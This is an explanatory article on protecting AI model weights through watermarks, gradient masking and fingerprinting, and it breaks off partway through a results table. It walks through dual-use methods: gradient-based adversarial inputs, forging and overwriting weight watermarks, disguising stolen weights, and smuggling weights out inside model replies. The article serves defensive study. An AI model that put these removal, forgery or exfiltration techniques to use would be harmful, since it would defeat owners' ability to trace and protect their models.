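# Watermarking and gradient masking as protections for AI models, and their limits

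## What is being protected, and from whom

A trained AI model is in practice a large file of numbers and a fairly short program that runs them. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and pass it off as their own work. Watermarking and gradient masking are two ways of protecting a model by changing the model itself. A watermark is a mark the owner adds to recognise copies later. Gradient masking hides the information an attacker would use to find inputs the model gets wrong. The two methods address different threats, and neither stops anyone from copying the file.

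### Weights

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. In its study of how to protect weights from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) uses "weights" to mean every parameter that a model learns in training.

Finding the right values for a model's weights is expensive. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed. Using the values costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to the same report. A thief also needs the architecture, the plan by which the numbers combine, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might work it out from their structure. Stealing the weights therefore gives a thief nearly everything the owner paid for.

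### Two gradients

A gradient measures how fast, and in which direction, a model's error changes when its weights or its input change slightly. Weight gradients and input gradients are useful to quite different people.

Take a spam filter with one weight, w, and one input, x, a number for how much a message sounds like spam. The filter multiplies the two and blocks any message that scores above 5. With w = 3 and x = 2 the score is 6, so the filter blocks the message. Suppose the message really is spam and its ideal score would have been 7. Taking the squared difference as the error E:

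E = (wx − 7)² = (6 − 7)² = 1

The gradient with respect to the weight is 2(wx − 7)x = −4. Because it is negative, raising w slightly lowers the error. At w = 3.1, for example, the score is 6.2 and the error is 0.64. Training repeats this kind of step many times, adjusting all the weights at once. A thief retraining a stolen model also uses the gradient with respect to the weights.

The gradient with respect to the input is 2(wx − 7)w = −6. A spammer can't change w but writes the message, and can tell from the negative gradient that lowering x will increase the filter's error. If the spammer rewords the message until x = 1.6, the score drops to 4.8 and the message gets through.

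The reworded message is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradients are an effective way to find such inputs.

The attack budget is the limit on how much an attacker may change the input. The attack above works if the spammer may move x by up to 0.4. With a limit of 0.3, the lowest reachable value is x = 1.7, the score is 5.1 and the filter still blocks the message. A claim that a filter is robust therefore means very little without a stated budget. For images, researchers usually set the budget as a distance between the original picture and the altered one, small enough that a person sees no difference. A budget is harder to define for text, because words don't change by small fractions and the altered version has to keep its meaning.

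The same toy filter shows what gradient masking does. Suppose the filter returns only "blocked" or "passed" and hides the score. Moving x from 2 to 1.99 now has no visible effect. The gradient of the verdict is zero, so an attacker who relies on it can't tell which way to change x. But a message with x = 1.6 still gets through, as it did before, and a spammer can find this weak spot by trying a few different wordings.

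### White-box and black-box access

Someone with white-box access to a model can read its weights, while someone with black-box access can only send it inputs and see the outputs. NIST defines a white-box attacker as someone who also knows the training data and architecture, so that a system can be tested against the worst case.

An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients directly. If the weights are secret, the attacker can still estimate gradients from how the model's confidence changes between queries, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the real one. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

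When an owner looks for copies of a model, the other side holds the weights, and the verifier (the owner or whoever runs the test on the owner's behalf) may have no access to them. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) describes two situations for models that handle both images and text. A white-box auditor can read the suspect model's parameters, architecture and internal activity, while a black-box auditor can send only a limited number of queries and see the text that comes back, perhaps with the probabilities behind it. A service that returns only text gives the verifier much less to work with than one that also returns probabilities.

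### How an owner loses a model

Most obviously, somebody can steal a model's files. RAND lists 38 methods, from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies an intruder who has already broken into the server and smuggles the weights out over the network, hidden in the model's ordinary replies. The leaks that have become public are less elaborate. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The chief executive of the French company Mistral then confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a business partner with early access (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*).

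A stolen file is an exact copy, so it contains any mark that was in the original. What the owner can do with the mark depends on what the thief does with the file. Mistral could download "miqu" from a public website and inspect it. If a thief keeps the files private and sells access to the model, the owner can only send it questions and read its answers, as *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), a proposal for marking language models, points out. *EverTracer* (2025), another such proposal, goes further and calls full white-box access an unrealistic assumption. That seems right for a careful commercial thief, but it's too pessimistic as a general rule, since anyone could download "miqu".

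The second route needs no theft, because some developers publish their weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own hardware and adjust it, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. A closed model such as Claude runs only where its developer allows. Open weights often come with a licence that, for example, forbids commercial use or requires credit to the original authors. In 2024 the team behind Llama3-V released the model without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the open model they had derived it from. After public scrutiny they acknowledged this and withdrew Llama3-V, Xu and colleagues report.

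Here the copier was allowed to download the files, and the offence is what they did afterwards, which usually includes modifying the model. The copier may train the model further on new data (fine-tuning), delete some of the weights (pruning), store them with fewer digits (quantisation) or blend them with another model's weights (merging). A mark has to survive all of these changes to be useful. The owner's access to the modified model again depends on whether the copier publishes it or runs it as a service.

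Reuse can also make a model look like a copy of another when it isn't. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B are separate image-and-text models built on the same language model, Qwen2. Huang and colleagues found that tests designed for text-only models can fail to tell such models apart, because the tests mainly measure the part the models share. An owner who relies on similarity alone may accuse someone who did nothing wrong.

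In the third route, a rival sends a large number of queries to the public interface and trains a new model, the student, on the answers, without touching the original's files. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has publicly alleged that others did it to Claude. The student has its own weights, and a mark in the original's weights can't pass into them, so checking them for the mark would fail even if the rival published them. A pattern in the original's outputs can pass to the student, because the student learns from those outputs. The loss is also less complete than with a stolen file, because students distilled through queries typically perform well below the original, as Brown and colleagues note.

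An owner can put a watermark in the model's weights, where only someone with white-box access can read it. The owner can also put it in the model's answers to a secret set of inputs, called a trigger set, where anyone who knows the secret and can query the model can check it. A third option is to add a slight statistical bias to everything the model writes.

| Route | What the copier has | Owner's likely access to the copy | Mark that can work |
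|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak | The exact weights | White-box if somebody posts the files, black-box if the thief runs a service | Trigger set; with white-box access, also a mark in the weights |
| Reuse against the licence | The weights, usually modified | White-box if the copier publishes the result, otherwise black-box | The same, if the mark survives the changes |
| Imitation through the interface | Only the outputs | Usually black-box | A bias in ordinary outputs that the student picks up |

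Strictly, a watermark is something the owner adds to a model, and a fingerprint is a trait the model already had. An owner must therefore add a watermark before the model is taken, but can look for a fingerprint afterwards. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" for both, as do many papers on language models, including *From Bits to Beliefs*, whose "fingerprint" is an owner's signature trained into the model.

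### What each protection can do at best

If a watermark works, the owner of a stolen model can show that a suspect model came from theirs and take that evidence to a court, a hosting platform or the press, but the watermark doesn't prevent the theft. Of the three defences against theft over a network that Brown and colleagues examined, they found watermarking the most promising because it is cheap and reasonably robust. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is less enthusiastic in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It thinks that people can get around marks in weights with some effort, but that the marks could still be useful, much as fingerprints are in criminal investigations. The comparison is fair in that many burglars leave fingerprints even though they could wear gloves. But fingerprint evidence also depends on innocent people not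 matching, and a watermark test that independently made models sometimes pass is worse than no test.

Gradient masking, by contrast, is meant to make attacks on the model fail, usually searches for adversarial examples, by denying the attacker useful gradients. At best, the attacker gives up or runs out of time. As the spam filter above shows, a defence can achieve this without reducing the number of inputs the model gets wrong. Masking also does not prevent copying, since someone who copies the model's files gets the whole model, mask included.

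Ordinary security measures are meant to prevent copying of the weights. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. Its 2024 report sets out five levels of defence, matched to five grades of attacker. It concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the top grade, the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take about five years. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a newer hardware-based approach, the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The weights are sent encrypted, and a key broker releases the decryption key only after the receiving machine has proved cryptographically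 that it meets the builder's conditions. The standard is a developer preview, its 91 public checks run on synthetic evidence, and the broker can't distinguish a legitimate signing key from one that an attacker has already extracted from the chip. None of these controls helps once the owner has published the weights, and none stops a rival from distilling a model through its interface, because that doesn't require access to the weight files.

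### The attacker knows the method

The usual standard for judging either protection is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows exactly how the protection works and lacks only the key. The reasons for this assumption are practical. Researchers publish these methods, engineers change jobs, and an owner who wants to convince a court will eventually have to explain the test to the other side.

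*VertMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for language models that specialise in one field, states the assumption explicitly. The thief may know the general mechanism and may have the marked weights, which they can prune or retrain. They do not know the owner's secret, the trigger words derived from it, the words those triggers map to, or the data used for the final check. The watermark fails this standard if it survives only because the thief does not know about VertMark.

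A serious attacker who knows how a defence works will design an attack around it, called an adaptive attack. NIST observes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against rather weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke them. It wants researchers to test new defences against adaptive attacks from the start.

This standard is harder for gradient masking to meet than for watermarking. A watermark has a key that can be kept secret from the attacker, while gradient masking usually has none. Once the attacker realises that the gradients are useless, the obvious next step is to find a search direction another way, and the black-box methods above already do that without reading any gradients.

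A thief trying to remove a watermark also faces different limits. They can change the weights as much as they like provided the model stays useful, but they are limited by money, data and lost quality. A watermark works if removing it costs as much as training a new model, even though a determined thief could still remove it, but it fails if an afternoon of fine-tuning is enough.

The analogy with cryptography is limited because some ciphers have a formal proof of security under stated conditions, while NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Most defences are therefore trusted because they seem to work. Keeping a trigger set secret is sensible, but it doesn't give the watermark the strength of an encryption key. The evidence for a watermark or gradient masking comes from failed attempts to defeat it by capable people who knew how it worked,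 and that evidence is only as good as their attempts.

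## Identifying a model from its weights

A neural network has far more weights than it needs, and many different settings of them work about equally well, so an owner can steer training towards a setting that also contains a hidden message. Anyone with the weights and a secret key can read the message. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues believed they were the first to do this when they published *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and most later schemes for marking weights build on theirs.

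### Writing a message into the weights

The owner picks one layer and draws a secret table of random numbers, X, with one row per bit of the message and one column per weight. To read bit j, the verifier multiplies every weight wᵢ by the matching number in row j, adds up the products and checks the sign:

bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

This gives a string of bits for any model, but in an unmarked one they are no better than coin tosses. To make them match the message, the owner trains the model on a combined error:

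E = E₀ + λE_R

E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

E₀ is the error on the model's real task, and bⱼ is the bit the owner wants for row j. yⱼ is row j's sum mapped to a value between 0 and 1, with large positive sums landing near 1 and large negative sums near 0. E_R is the binary cross-entropy, which shrinks as each yⱼ approaches its bit. λ, which was 0.01 in the experiments, sets how much the watermark counts relative to the real task. Training changes the weights but not the key.

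In this example, a layer has five weights, (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4), and the message is 1010. The key contains only +1 and −1 to keep the sums easy.

| Key row | Sum before | Bit before | Bit wanted | Sum after one step | Bit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + − + − | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| − + + + + | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 | 0 |
| + − − + + | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| − − + − − | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |

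The fourth bit starts out wrong. One training step on E_R alone, with a step size of 0.1, moves the weights to about (0.68, −0.19, 0.12, 0.21, −0.37) and corrects that bit. The other three sums also move further from zero, which makes later changes to the weights less likely to flip their bits.

Uchida and colleagues used a random key to put a 256-bit message into a small image classifier, in a layer that gave them 576 numbers to work with. The marked network got 7.97% of its test images wrong, against 8.04% for an unmarked one, so the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy. Simpler keys, which stored each bit in a single weight or in the difference between two, raised the error slightly and visibly distorted the distribution of the weights, which could alert a thief to the mark. When the researchers instead added the mark after training, by editing the weights until every bit was right,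 the error rose to 10.57%.

The message had no wrong bits after further training, and it also survived pruning of 65% of the layer's weights. After 80% were pruned, two of the 256 bits were wrong. Writing a second mark over the first did more damage, flipping 30.9% of the original bits in the layer with 576 numbers, 8.6% in one with 1,152 and 0.4% in one with 2,304. These overwriting figures are preliminary, but they suggest that an owner should choose a large layer and a short message.

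### Dating a leak

Uchida and colleagues suggest correcting the two wrong bits with an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits to a message so that a reader can repair mistakes. The simplest code repeats every bit three times, and the reader takes the majority value. BCH codes, the family they mention, need far fewer extra bits.

Brown and colleagues designed their forensic watermark to let an owner identify when and where a stolen copy leaked. It uses a BCH code to encode a 128-bit payload. In the main text of their paper, they describe the payload as the layer's time and origin (such as the data centre or server), but in the appendix they specify only a timestamp. An owner following the appendix would need a log showing which server held which timestamp.

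The owner pads the payload with zeros to 447 bits, and the code, BCH(511,447), adds 64 check bits to make 511. The owner then adds more zeros to bring the total to 640, selects R weights from one layer, and gives each of the 640 bits its own random pattern of +1s and −1s across all R weights. Each pattern is scaled to an amplitude of 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. The owner adds the scaled pattern to the weights if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. Engineers call this a spread-spectrum mark because each bit is spread across all the selected weights.

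To read a bit, the verifier multiplies the R weights by that bit's pattern and adds up the results. The bit's R small contributions all have the same sign and add up to 6σ√R. The layer's original weights, multiplied by random signs, mostly cancel and leave about σ√R. The factor of 6 in the amplitude therefore makes the signal about six times as strong as the noise from the original weights. The other 639 patterns also add noise, but very little if R is large.

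Brown and colleagues also adjust the mark to protect it from later training. They run one batch of text through the model, compute the gradient g for the selected weights, and remove the part of the mark Δw that lies along it:

Δw ← Δw − (gᵀΔw / ‖g‖²) g

With two weights, g = (3, 4) and a mark of (1, 0), the adjusted mark is (0.64, −0.48). Its dot product with g is zero, so a small training step along g neither strengthens nor weakens the mark. But the adjustment covers only one direction, computed from one batch of text, and a thief's training will move the weights in many others. Most of the mark's durability probably comes from spreading it across many weights.

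Computing the mark takes 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, once the weights and text are loaded. An owner could therefore give every server a different mark and renew it often.

After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong. Brown and colleagues conclude from this that the decoder recovers the whole payload, but an error rate below 3% doesn't by itself guarantee that. A 511-bit BCH code needs up to nine check bits for each error it is guaranteed to correct, so 64 check bits are enough for about seven errors, or 1.4% of the bits. An error rate of 3% would mean about 15 errors.

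The paper reports full recovery, and the ratio of signal to noise barely moved during training, so the real error rates were probably well below the ceiling. The decoder could also make use of the fact that 319 of the 447 message bits are zeros that the verifier knows in advance. Filling these in would leave only 192 uncertain bits, and a 3% error rate would then mean about six errors. An owner who keeps a list of every mark issued could also skip the decoder and look for the closest match.

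The small amount of training in the test is a bigger worry. The thief in the same paper compresses the stolen weights and repairs the model with up to 1 billion tokens of training, over 800 times as much as the test of the mark used. Brown and colleagues also say they did not test deliberate removal. Their result supports using the mark against a thief who doesn't know about it and changes the model only lightly.

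### Forged and overwritten marks

Under the original scheme of Uchida and colleagues, a thief can make a stolen model appear to contain their own message without changing the model. They draw a random key, read the bits, and reverse every sign in each row that gives the wrong bit, which reverses the row's sum. The new key then gives the thief's message perfectly, and it looks exactly like a legitimate key because the random numbers are as likely to be positive as negative. The same trick works on the patterns of the forensic watermark, though it matters less to an owner who only wants to trace a leak.

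Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, tested a slower version of this attack, in which the thief freezes the weights and trains the key. It produced a perfect match every time against the original scheme. Their own scheme, NeuralMark, blocks the attack by not letting anyone choose the mark freely. The owner feeds the key into a cryptographic hash function, which anyone can compute but nobody can practically reverse, and the 256-bit output is the mark. The verifier checks that the key produces the mark. Reversing one sign in the key gives a completely different mark, so a forger can't reach a match through small improvements.

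NeuralMark also uses the mark to choose which weights will hold it. The owner lays the mark along the list of weights, repeating it as often as necessary, keeps the weights that line up with a 1 and drops the rest. The owner then does the same to the shortened list. Take 16 weights, an owner whose mark is 1010 and a thief whose mark is 0110:

- After one round the owner has weights 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. The thief has 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15, so they share four.
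- After two rounds the owner has 1, 5, 9 and 13, and the thief has 3, 6, 11 and 14. They share none.

A thief who writes a second mark over the first will therefore mostly change other weights. Each round keeps about half of the list, so the four rounds that Yao and colleagues used for image models leave about one weight in sixteen, and a thief's selection would on average include about a sixteenth of the owner's. Before embedding the mark, the owner also averages the selected weights in groups, which smooths out small disturbances from pruning or further training.

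In the overwriting test, the attacker knew which layer held the mark, had the original training data and could train for 100 passes through it. Even when the attacker embedded a new mark at 1,000 times the original strength, all of NeuralMark's bits remained correct. In one such test, the older scheme kept only 53.9% of its bits, about the same as an unmarked model. A high enough learning rate did break NeuralMark, but it also made the classifier much less accurate. On one task, a learning rate of 0.1 reduced the matching bits to 60.5% and accuracy to about 52%, compared with about 71% accuracy under milder attacks.

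The forging test is much weaker evidence. Yao and colleagues tried ten random marks, which matched about half the bits, as expected from guessing. Their main argument against forgery is a probability calculation. They accept a match when at least 226 of 256 bits (88.28%) agree, and put the chance of one random mark passing below 1 in 2¹²⁸. Adding up the probabilities gives a chance closer to 1 in 2¹²⁶, but no forger could make that many attempts either. The evidence about performance comes from small image models and two versions of GPT-2, so the method still needs a test on a large current model.

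### Comparing two models without a mark

An owner who only wants to know whether a suspect model came from theirs may not need a watermark, because they can compare it with the original. To identify which copy leaked, though, the owner can put a different watermark in each one, since a comparison can't distinguish copies that were identical when distributed.

The simplest method lists all the weights of each model and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 100% for identical directions and close to zero for unrelated ones. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with ten models derived from it and four trained from scratch, including Meta's LLaMA-2. The derived models scored at least 99.5% and the independent ones at most 1.5%. When the researchers tried to train a derived model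 to lose this similarity, its performance fell to the level of random guessing.

An easier way for a thief to disguise a stolen model is to change its weights without changing its answers. Parts of a language model use two tables of weights only through their product, so the thief can double one and halve the other. The thief can also reorder the units inside a layer. Such changes can scramble a watermark or a naive comparison of weights. HuRef therefore compares combinations of weights that stay the same under these changes, much as 2 × 3 and 4 × 1.5 are both 6. On these combinations, the ten derived models scored between 91% and 99.95%, and the independent ones scored no higher than 3.2%.

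Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare what happens inside the models when they process the same text. They take 200 questions with answers and record the activity of one layer in each model. For each model they then make a table showing how similar its responses are to every pair of questions. Two related models should find the same questions alike. With K_X and K_Y as these tables for the two models, the score is

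CKA = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

where HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)², m is the number of questions and H subtracts the averages. The score runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the units in a layer has no effect on it, because it doesn't change how similar two responses are. The two models can even have layers of different sizes.

Models derived from Llama 2 averaged 0.96 in this test, and unrelated models averaged 0.24. Zhang and colleagues also ran HuRef's measure on models that other developers had changed heavily.

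| Model derived from Llama 2 | Main change | HuRef's measure | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Training on 370 million tokens | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-llama-2-7b | Training on 13 billion tokens | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Llemma | Training on 700 billion tokens | 0.226 | 0.996 |
| Sheared-llama-1.3b | Pruning, then further training | 0.351 | 0.968 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the low scores as failures of HuRef. That's a little harsh, since a score of 0.226 is far above any that the four independent models reached in HuRef's own test. A verifier using a threshold of 0.1 would have flagged all four models in the table. But REEF leaves a wider gap between the scores of related and unrelated models, so its results depend less on the choice of threshold.

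### How often the comparisons are wrong

HuRef and REEF don't specify how high a similarity score must be before chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) provides a test that does. It starts by assuming that the developers trained the two models separately, each from its own random starting weights. The order of the hidden units in one model would then be unrelated to their order in the other. The verifier can shuffle the units of one model many times, measure the similarity each time, and compare these results with the similarity of the original pair. An independent pair has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 shuffled versions.

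This number is a p-value, and it lets the verifier choose the rate of false alarms in advance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* examined 21 models, 12 derived from Llama 2 and nine trained independently. The test found every related pair among the 210 possible pairs, with extremely small p-values. An owner who searches many models needs such small values, because a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false matches among 100,000 independent models.

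A thief can escape the exact version by shuffling the model's units, because the test relies on their original order. A second version first matches up the units by their activity, and it works even if the thief shuffles them or changes the architecture. It can also show which parts of a model are related. It doesn't give exact p-values, although the researchers found that its results behave like p-values in practice.

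*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that HuRef and REEF both named the right base model for all 48 derived models in its comparison. Every one of those models came from one of the six candidate families, so the test couldn't produce a false accusation against an independent developer. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also tests unrelated pairs. In its comparison of 29 pairs, an adapted version of HuRef and a new test based on the weights alone both separated related from unrelated models without error.

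Twenty-nine pairs are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if all of them had been unrelated, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The wide gap between the scores makes so high a rate unlikely, but it doesn't replace testing thousands of independent models. The spectral study leaves accidental matches in large registries to future work.

These error rates also assume that nobody rigs the comparison. HuRef's calculation uses a selection of words as input, and *SELF* (2025) shows that a dishonest accuser can choose words that make unrelated models look related. In one case, Alibaba's independently developed Qwen1.5-7B appeared closely related to Llama 2, although neither model had changed. SELF instead computes the fingerprint from properties of the weights that need no input, as Xu and colleagues explain. REEF, like HuRef, depends on input text.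 Its gap between related and unrelated models was about 0.8 on one set of questions and 0.5 on another, so the parties should agree on the text before the test.

Even a genuine match shows only that two models share an ancestor. That ancestor may be an open model that both teams had the right to use, as with the two models built on Qwen2. An accuser needs dates and records to show who copied whom.

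### Getting hold of the weights

All of these methods, with or without a mark, require the suspect model's weights. REEF and the second version of the independence test also require running the model and recording its internal activity, while the others need only the weight files. An owner can therefore use these methods on a leaked file like "miqu", but not on a model behind a paid service unless the operator helps.

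Zeng and colleagues propose a fingerprinting method for developers who keep their weights private. Each developer computes its model's fingerprint internally and publishes it as a picture, with related models producing similar pictures. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, shows that the developer calculated the fingerprint honestly. This could help a company demonstrate that it did not copy another model, but a thief would have no reason to take part unless a court ordered it.

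Identifying a model from its answers instead of its weights is currently less reliable. In the comparison where HuRef and REEF identified all 48 derived models, two methods that ask the model secret questions succeeded in 52% and 58% of cases.

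## Identifying a model from its answers to secret inputs

An owner who can only query a suspect model can test it with a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs that the original model was trained to answer in odd ways. A copy should repeat those answers, while an independently trained model should not. Attackers use the same technique, which security researchers call a backdoor, to make a model misbehave on chosen inputs.

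Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, list five standard criteria for such marks:

- Harmless: the mark doesn't make the model worse at its real work.
- Effective: a marked model passes the test.
- Reliable: other models fail the test.
- Robust: the test still works after certain changes to the weights, to the way the question reaches the model, or to the way the model picks its words.
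- Stealthy: whoever runs the suspect model can't easily tell a test question from an ordinary one.

### A hundred abstract pictures

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, built a mark of this kind for image classifiers. They took 100 abstract pictures unrelated to the classifier's task and gave each one a random class, such as "automobile". Because the pictures and labels are random, someone who learns a few of the pairs can't use them to guess the rest.

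The owner then trains the classifier on ordinary photos and trigger pictures together. Adi and colleagues added two triggers to every batch of 100 photos. With 50,000 training photos, each pass through the data uses each photo once and each of the 100 triggers ten times, which is plenty of repetition for the classifier to memorise the triggers' arbitrary answers.

Before any dispute, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to each picture and label, ideally on a public record with a timestamp. A commitment is a string computed from the secret and some random data. It doesn't reveal the secret, and the owner can't swap in a different secret later. This prevents someone from inventing a "trigger set" to match a model's answers after seeing them.

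To test a suspect, the owner reveals the pictures and labels to a judge, who makes three checks:

1. Every label is wrong for its picture. Otherwise a cheat could commit to ordinary photos with correct labels and claim every good classifier.
2. The pictures and labels match the published commitments.
3. The suspect gives the committed label for all but a small fraction of the pictures.

Adi and colleagues compared marked and unmarked classifiers on three standard collections of photos:

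| Photos | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Triggers matched, unmarked | Triggers matched, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

Training can add the watermark by changing a large network's answers to the abstract pictures while leaving its answers to ordinary photos almost unchanged. This works because the network has spare capacity and the abstract pictures look nothing like its usual inputs.

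Marks trained into a model from the start survived fine-tuning, even when the thief used as much data and as many training passes as the owner had. Marks that the owner added to a finished model were weaker. On CIFAR-100, a thief could remove most of the mark by resetting the last layer and retraining the whole network.

When Adi and colleagues retrained watermarked classifiers for a different set of photos, 72% of the triggers still worked in one case and 62% in another. The new task had different classes, so they had to put the original output layer back for these tests. An owner can't do that through a public interface, so the two figures overstate how well the triggers would work if a thief retrained the model for a new task and sold access to it.

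The test also uses up the trigger set, because a thief who has seen the pictures can train the model to stop giving the secret answers. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several sets and revealing a different one each time, or proving the match with a zero-knowledge proof. They describe how such a proof could work but leave an efficient version as an open problem.

### Why copying through queries loses the mark

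A thief who copies the files gets the triggers along with everything else. A thief who trains a new model on the original's answers usually doesn't. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explain this with a toy network. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and should answer 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a secret rule that the answer is also 1 whenever x₂ = −1. This formula does both jobs:

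score = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

R turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. A positive score means the answer is 1. For ordinary inputs, the formula equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, which performs the real task. When x₂ = −1, it equals x₁, so the answer is 1 for any positive x₁.

The thief sends ordinary inputs, collects the answers and trains a copy, which ends up as

score = 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1

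| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original's score | Original's answer | Copy's score | Copy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| (0.9, −1) | 0.90 | 1 | −0.14 | 0 |

The copy does the real task well but has lost the mark. The thief didn't try to remove the mark and needn't have known it existed. None of the queries had x₂ = −1, so the answers contained no information about what the original does there.

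Jia and colleagues saw the same separation in a small network with 32 neurons that reads handwritten digits. Pictures with a trigger activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. In effect, the network handled the two kinds of picture separately, so a thief who queries it only with ordinary digits copies only the part that handles those. This separation lets the owner add a trigger set with little effect on the model's ordinary answers, but it also makes the trigger set easy to lose when the model is copied.

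### Tying triggers to ordinary inputs

The remedy that Jia and colleagues propose is to make the network use the same neurons for both. The owner takes ordinary pictures of one class, say the digit 1, adds a small white square to each, and labels them as another class, say 7. Normal training would treat the square as a separate thing to learn. Entangled watermarking adds a term to the error that favours networks in which marked 1s and ordinary 7s look alike internally:

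E = E₀ − κ Σ SNNL

E₀ is the usual classification error, κ sets the strength of the mark, and the sum runs over the network's layers. SNNL, the soft nearest neighbour loss, measures how thoroughly two groups of points mix:

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖zᵢ − zₖ‖²/T) ]

Here zᵢ is the network's internal activity for picture i, j runs over the other pictures in the same group, k runs over all the other pictures, and T sets how close two points must be to count as neighbours. The fraction is the share of a picture's neighbourhood that belongs to its own group.

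Suppose there are two marked 1s and two ordinary 7s. If the groups lie far apart, each picture's only close neighbour is from its own group, so the fraction is about 1 and SNNL is about 0. If all four pictures are equally far from one another, only one of each picture's three neighbours is from its own group, so the fraction is 1/3 and SNNL is log 3, or about 1.1. Because the formula subtracts SNNL, training pushes the groups together. A thief who copies the network's treatment of ordinary 7s then tends to copy the mark as well.

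The test assumed a thief who knew the network's architecture and queried it with the owner's own training data. On average over six combinations of data and network, the copies gave the intended answer to 38.4% of entangled triggers, compared with 5.8% for a mark in the style of Adi and colleagues. These rates exclude matches that an unmarked model would also produce. The rate for entangled triggers ranged from 18.7% for CIFAR-10 to 65.7% for handwritten digits. Even the original CIFAR-10 model gave the intended answer to only 25.7% of its triggers. Entanglement lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average, and by more than 3 points in one network.

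Other researchers have since built triggers from ordinary training data. In *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) combine two training pictures into one and label the result as a third class. They also switch off random weights during training to spread the mark through the network. They report that verification always succeeded after fine-tuning and pruning, but they designed the mark to protect against a thief who has the model's files.

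*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to thieves who copy a model by querying it. Each trigger is a collage of four shrunken training pictures, each from a different class. The owner chooses classes that differ widely, so that the collages cover as much of the ordinary task as possible. The owner then gives all the collages the same label, the one an unmarked model is least likely to assign them. Training makes the model treat the collages more like ordinary members of that class.

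Next, the owner simulates the theft by training a substitute model on the marked model's answers. The owner keeps only the collages to which both the marked model and the substitute give the chosen label, but an unmarked model does not. The final test uses the 2,000 collages on which the substitute is most confident. If a suspect model gives the chosen label to more than 20% of them, the owner treats it as stolen.

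Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of theft on three collections of pictures. The thief started from a few of the owner's training pictures, used public photos, or generated artificial images. In each case the thief saw either the original's full probabilities or only its top answer. All 18 stolen copies passed the 20% threshold, with rates between 31.5% and 100%. The results for theft with public photos, an attack known as Knockoff, were:

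| Pictures | What the thief saw | Accuracy of the DeepTracer copy | DeepTracer | Adi and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Probabilities | 87.2% | 100% | 40.0% | 0% |
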